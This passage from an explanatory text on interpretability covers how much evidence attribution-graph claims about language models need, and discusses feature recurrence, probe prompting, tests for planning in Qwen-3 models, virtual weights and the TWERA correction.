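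Other predictions failed. Activating the "unknown name" features on the Jordan prompt wasn't enough to make the model refuse. Many of the successful interventions also needed strengths well above the features' normal activations. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that they have found only part of the mechanism.

### From one prompt to a general mechanism

A claim based on attribution graphs can cover one prompt, a family of similar prompts or the model in general. The wider the claim, the more evidence it needs:

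| Claim | Example | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| This path contributed here | The model went from Dallas through Texas to Austin on this prompt | One graph, plus interventions on the same prompt |
| The path recurs across a family of prompts | The model goes through the state for most US cities in this question | Prompts chosen before anyone sees their graphs, one test for all of them, and a count of the failures |
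| The model has a general mechanism | The model looks up intermediate facts in the same way for many kinds of question | Several families with different wording and subjects, correct predictions on new ones, and a search for exceptions |

Published graphs are mostly successes, so it matters how often the method fails. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They describe their case studies as existence proofs, meaning evidence that a mechanism operates in certain contexts, and call them "undoubtedly a biased sample".

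An unreadable graph doesn't show whether the model used a mechanism, so the success rate doesn't measure how often the model uses it. Suppose a team computes graphs for 48 prompts, can read 12 of them, and finds the same step in all 12. The model uses that step on at least 25 percent of the prompts and possibly on all of them. If the team reports only "12 out of 12", the reader can't tell how uncertain the result is.

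Finding a mechanism on every prompt in a small sample is weak evidence that it is present on every prompt in the family. If the mechanism is absent on 14 percent of the family's prompts, a random sample of 20 has about a 5 percent chance of including none of them.

Lindsey and colleagues found features for a planned word in about half the rhyming poems they examined. For example, given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Haiku activated features for "rabbit" and "habit" before it began the second line, which ended in "rabbit". In the other half of the poems, the dictionary may have lacked the right feature or the model may not have planned.

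They also inserted the features for "rabbit" or "green" into a random sample of 25 poems, and the model ended its line with the inserted word in 70 percent of cases. This shows that the model can usually use a plan once it has one, but not how often it makes one on its own.

### Whether the same features return

The simplest test of recurrence is to compare which features appear on different prompts, but it tends to understate how much the mechanisms have in common. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. Features were also less general in larger dictionaries.

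Dictionaries split a broad concept into features for narrower contexts, so two graphs can show the same step without sharing a node for it. Lindsey and colleagues therefore treat the amount of generalization they find as a lower bound. Grouping related features reduces the problem, but the researcher then has to decide which features count as the same.

The overlap between prompts also depends on whether researchers count all active features or only those in the pruned graphs. Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Of the 27 features in the groups they identified as multilingual, 20 were active on all three prompts, but only 10 appeared in all three pruned graphs. Someone who compared only the published graphs would think that half of those 20 features were missing from at least one language.

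Swapping features between prompts is a better test because it shows whether the features have the same effect in each prompt. The researchers replaced the "opposite" features in each language's prompt with "synonym" features from an English prompt. Haiku then produced a synonym in the right language every time, but the inserted features had to be about four times their normal strength to change the answer.

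A single feature can also perform the same computation in very different texts. The feature that helps Haiku add numbers ending in 6 and 9 also fires in tables of astronomical measurements and in academic citations. In one citation, the model had to predict the publication year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. Adding 36 to 1959, the year before the journal began, gives 1995. When the researchers replaced the 6-and-9 feature with one for adding 9 and 9, the prediction changed to 1998.

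This result is strong evidence that the feature performs addition outside explicit arithmetic problems. It doesn't show how often Haiku relies on the feature, because the researchers found the examples by searching for texts on which the feature was active. That search would miss texts in which Haiku adds 6 and 9 without the feature.

Graphs can also share features because they have the same target. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* traces back from a linear probe instead of an output token. The probe is a simple classifier that detects a concept, such as toxicity, in the residual stream. Across prompts, the graphs had different peripheral features but shared a core of features that became active early and remained active through the later layers. Part of this overlap probably arises because every graph for a concept uses the same probe direction as its target, so a feature that writes strongly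 along that direction will have a large edge to the target whenever it is active.

The same paper shows that two graphs for one prompt can also differ. In Gemma 2 2B, removing the features found only in the toxicity graphs lowered the average toxicity score from 102.5 to 41.3 without changing the next token on any prompt. Removing the features found only in the ordinary output graphs changed the next token on every prompt but lowered the score only to 101.8. A path missing from the output graph may therefore still matter to how the model represents the text.

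### Tests on whole sets of prompts

Birardi and Paulo (2026), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, use additional prompts to label features and to test the labels. A feature's response to one prompt is often ambiguous. For example, one feature in Gemma 2 2B peaks on "is" in the prompt "The capital of the state containing Dallas is", which could mean that it just detects that word. They therefore ran it on several probe prompts, which are short sentences about the same concepts with different wording. In these prompts it peaked on "is", "the" and "as", always where "capital" came next, so they labeled it as a feature that promotes the word "capital".

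Fixed rules sort the features into groups based on these responses. To test the groups, the researchers suppress those for one entity, such as Dallas, Texas and Austin, and boost the corresponding groups from another prompt. An attempt succeeds if the model's continuation contains the start of the new answer. They developed the method on state capitals and then applied it unchanged to three other subjects:

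| Question | Pairs tested | Successes | Random features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of the state containing a city | 2,450 | 72.8% | 0.7% |
| Author of the book with a character | 90 | 77.8% | 0.0% |
| Founder of the company behind a product | 132 | 41.7% | 7.6% |
| First name of a painting's artist | 90 | 18.9% | 1.1% |

The random features matched the labeled ones in number and layer. On state capitals, the researchers also tried the most influential features in each graph regardless of label, and these succeeded in only 4.2 percent of cases. The labels therefore identify something that neither the number of features nor their influence explains.

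The results support a claim about families of prompts better than a claim about prompts in general. Success ranged from 19 to 78 percent among two-step questions, and the prompts for each subject shared a single template. A study of state capitals alone would have missed this variation.

The percentages are also best-case figures. For each pair, the researchers tried seven combinations of groups, searched for a better strength if the default failed, and counted the pair as a success if any attempt worked. The random control also included several attempts, so the comparison still favors the labeled features. But a user who had to choose one setting in advance would probably succeed less often.

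Hanna and Ameisen went further by defining what would count as planning before testing for it in five Qwen-3 models, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. A model plans if it has an internal representation of a word that meets two conditions:

- **Forward planning:** the representation causes the model to produce that word at least two tokens later.
- **Backward planning:** the representation also causes the model to choose preceding words that lead up to it.

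For instance, a feature for "Austin" on the word "Texas" in "The capital of Texas is Austin" might meet the first condition. It probably wouldn't meet the second, because the model would write "is" next whatever the capital was.

The 14-billion-parameter model chose "an" in more than 80 percent of the cases where the upcoming word required it, while the two smallest models always chose "a". The researchers used the same rule in every prompt to find the features for the planned word. Removing these features made "an" less likely where it was correct, and boosting them often corrected the models' mistakes. Neither change had much effect on sentences that required "a", the more common article. A similar test with "is" and "are" also gave evidence of planning, but one with the Spanish articles "el" and "la" was less successful.

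They then tried rhyming couplets, the setting in which Lindsey and colleagues had found planning in Haiku. When they replaced the rhyme features at the end of the first line with those for a different sound, the larger models produced the new rhyme in up to 40 percent of cases, which met the first condition. To test the second, they took the original second line and the one written under the intervention, removed the last word of each, and asked the model to finish it with the new rhyme. The model did about equally well with both, so the intervention hadn't led it to write a line that set up the new rhyme better.

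Planning therefore recurred in some tasks and models but not others, and the models appeared to use different circuits even for the successful tasks. Hanna and Ameisen conclude that the models have piecemeal planning abilities rather than one general planning mechanism. A few successful graphs from the largest model wouldn't have been enough to reach this conclusion.

### Weights that don't depend on a prompt

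Researchers can also look for general mechanisms by examining how features are connected in the replacement model itself. Only the connection that runs straight through the residual stream, from a source feature $s$ to a later feature $t$, has the same weight for every prompt. For a cross-layer transcoder, Ameisen and colleagues call this the virtual weight:

$$V_{st} = \Big\langle \sum_{\ell_s \le \ell < \ell_t} W_{dec,s}^{\ell_s \to \ell},\; W_{enc,t}^{\ell_t} \Big\rangle$$

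This is the dot product of everything the source writes before the target's layer with the target's encoder vector.

Virtual weights are hard to read because of interference. Millions of features share the residual stream, so most pairs overlap slightly by chance, including pairs that are never active together. In a stream of 2,560 dimensions, two unrelated vectors of length one typically have a dot product of about 0.02, positive or negative. Out of a million unrelated features, about 5,700 would have a dot product above 0.05 with a given encoder. A meaningful connection of the same size would not stand out from these chance overlaps.

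One solution is to study only the features used in a narrow domain. Ameisen and colleagues ran all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and kept the features that were active on at least 10 of them. Most of the remaining connections made sense. For example, features that promote numbers ending in 5 get input from features for adding 6 and 9 and from features for adding 7 and 8. The researchers could check every problem in this domain, so they didn't have to generalize from a sample.

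The architecture itself also supports one general claim about addition. No feature can detect that two numbers add up to 5 directly from the separate numbers. If $h(x, y)$ is the feature's input before its threshold and each number contributes separately, then

$$h(1,4) + h(2,3) = h(1,3) + h(2,4)$$

If the feature fires for both $1+4$ and $2+3$, the left side is high enough that the feature must also fire for $1+3$ or $2+4$, neither of which equals 5. The replacement model therefore needs an intermediate step for every prompt, such as features for particular pairs of digits.

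Outside such narrow domains, researchers can use data to filter out interference. Target-weighted expected residual attribution (TWERA) multiplies each virtual weight by a measure of how strongly the source tends to be active when the target is:

$$V_{st}^{TWERA} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[a_t\, a_s]}{\mathbb{E}[a_t]}\, V_{st}$$

If two features are never active together, their TWERA is zero, however large their virtual weight. For a feature that promotes the names of games, many of the largest virtual weights were connections to apparently unrelated concepts. TWERA removed many of these, kept a connection to a feature for the sport of ultimate frisbee, and ranked more of the connections that made sense higher.

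Lindsey and colleagues used TWERA to trace what activates features for harmful requests and found features for many specific kinds of harm. They also computed graphs for 200 varied harmful prompts and found several dozen features that were consistently influential when the model refused. These features were strongly connected to each other in the global weights, so the results of the two methods were consistent.

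But TWERA makes the results depend on data again. Suppose a virtual weight is 0.1 and the target always fires at the same strength. If the source is active on half of the tokens where the target fires, with an activation of 4 each time, TWERA is $0.5 \times 4 \times 0.1 = 0.2$. In a different collection of text, where the source is active at the same strength on only a tenth of the tokens where the target fires, TWERA falls to 0.04. The connection could then rank much lower, even though its virtual weight is the same.

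A weak connection can also rank highly if the features it links are often active together. Ameisen and colleagues found that many extremely small virtual weights had high TWERA values. The correction therefore removes interference but also changes which of the remaining connections look important.

TWERA can also remove real connections. If a feature for a familiar name always switches off a "can't answer" feature, the two are never active together, so TWERA gives their connection a value of zero.
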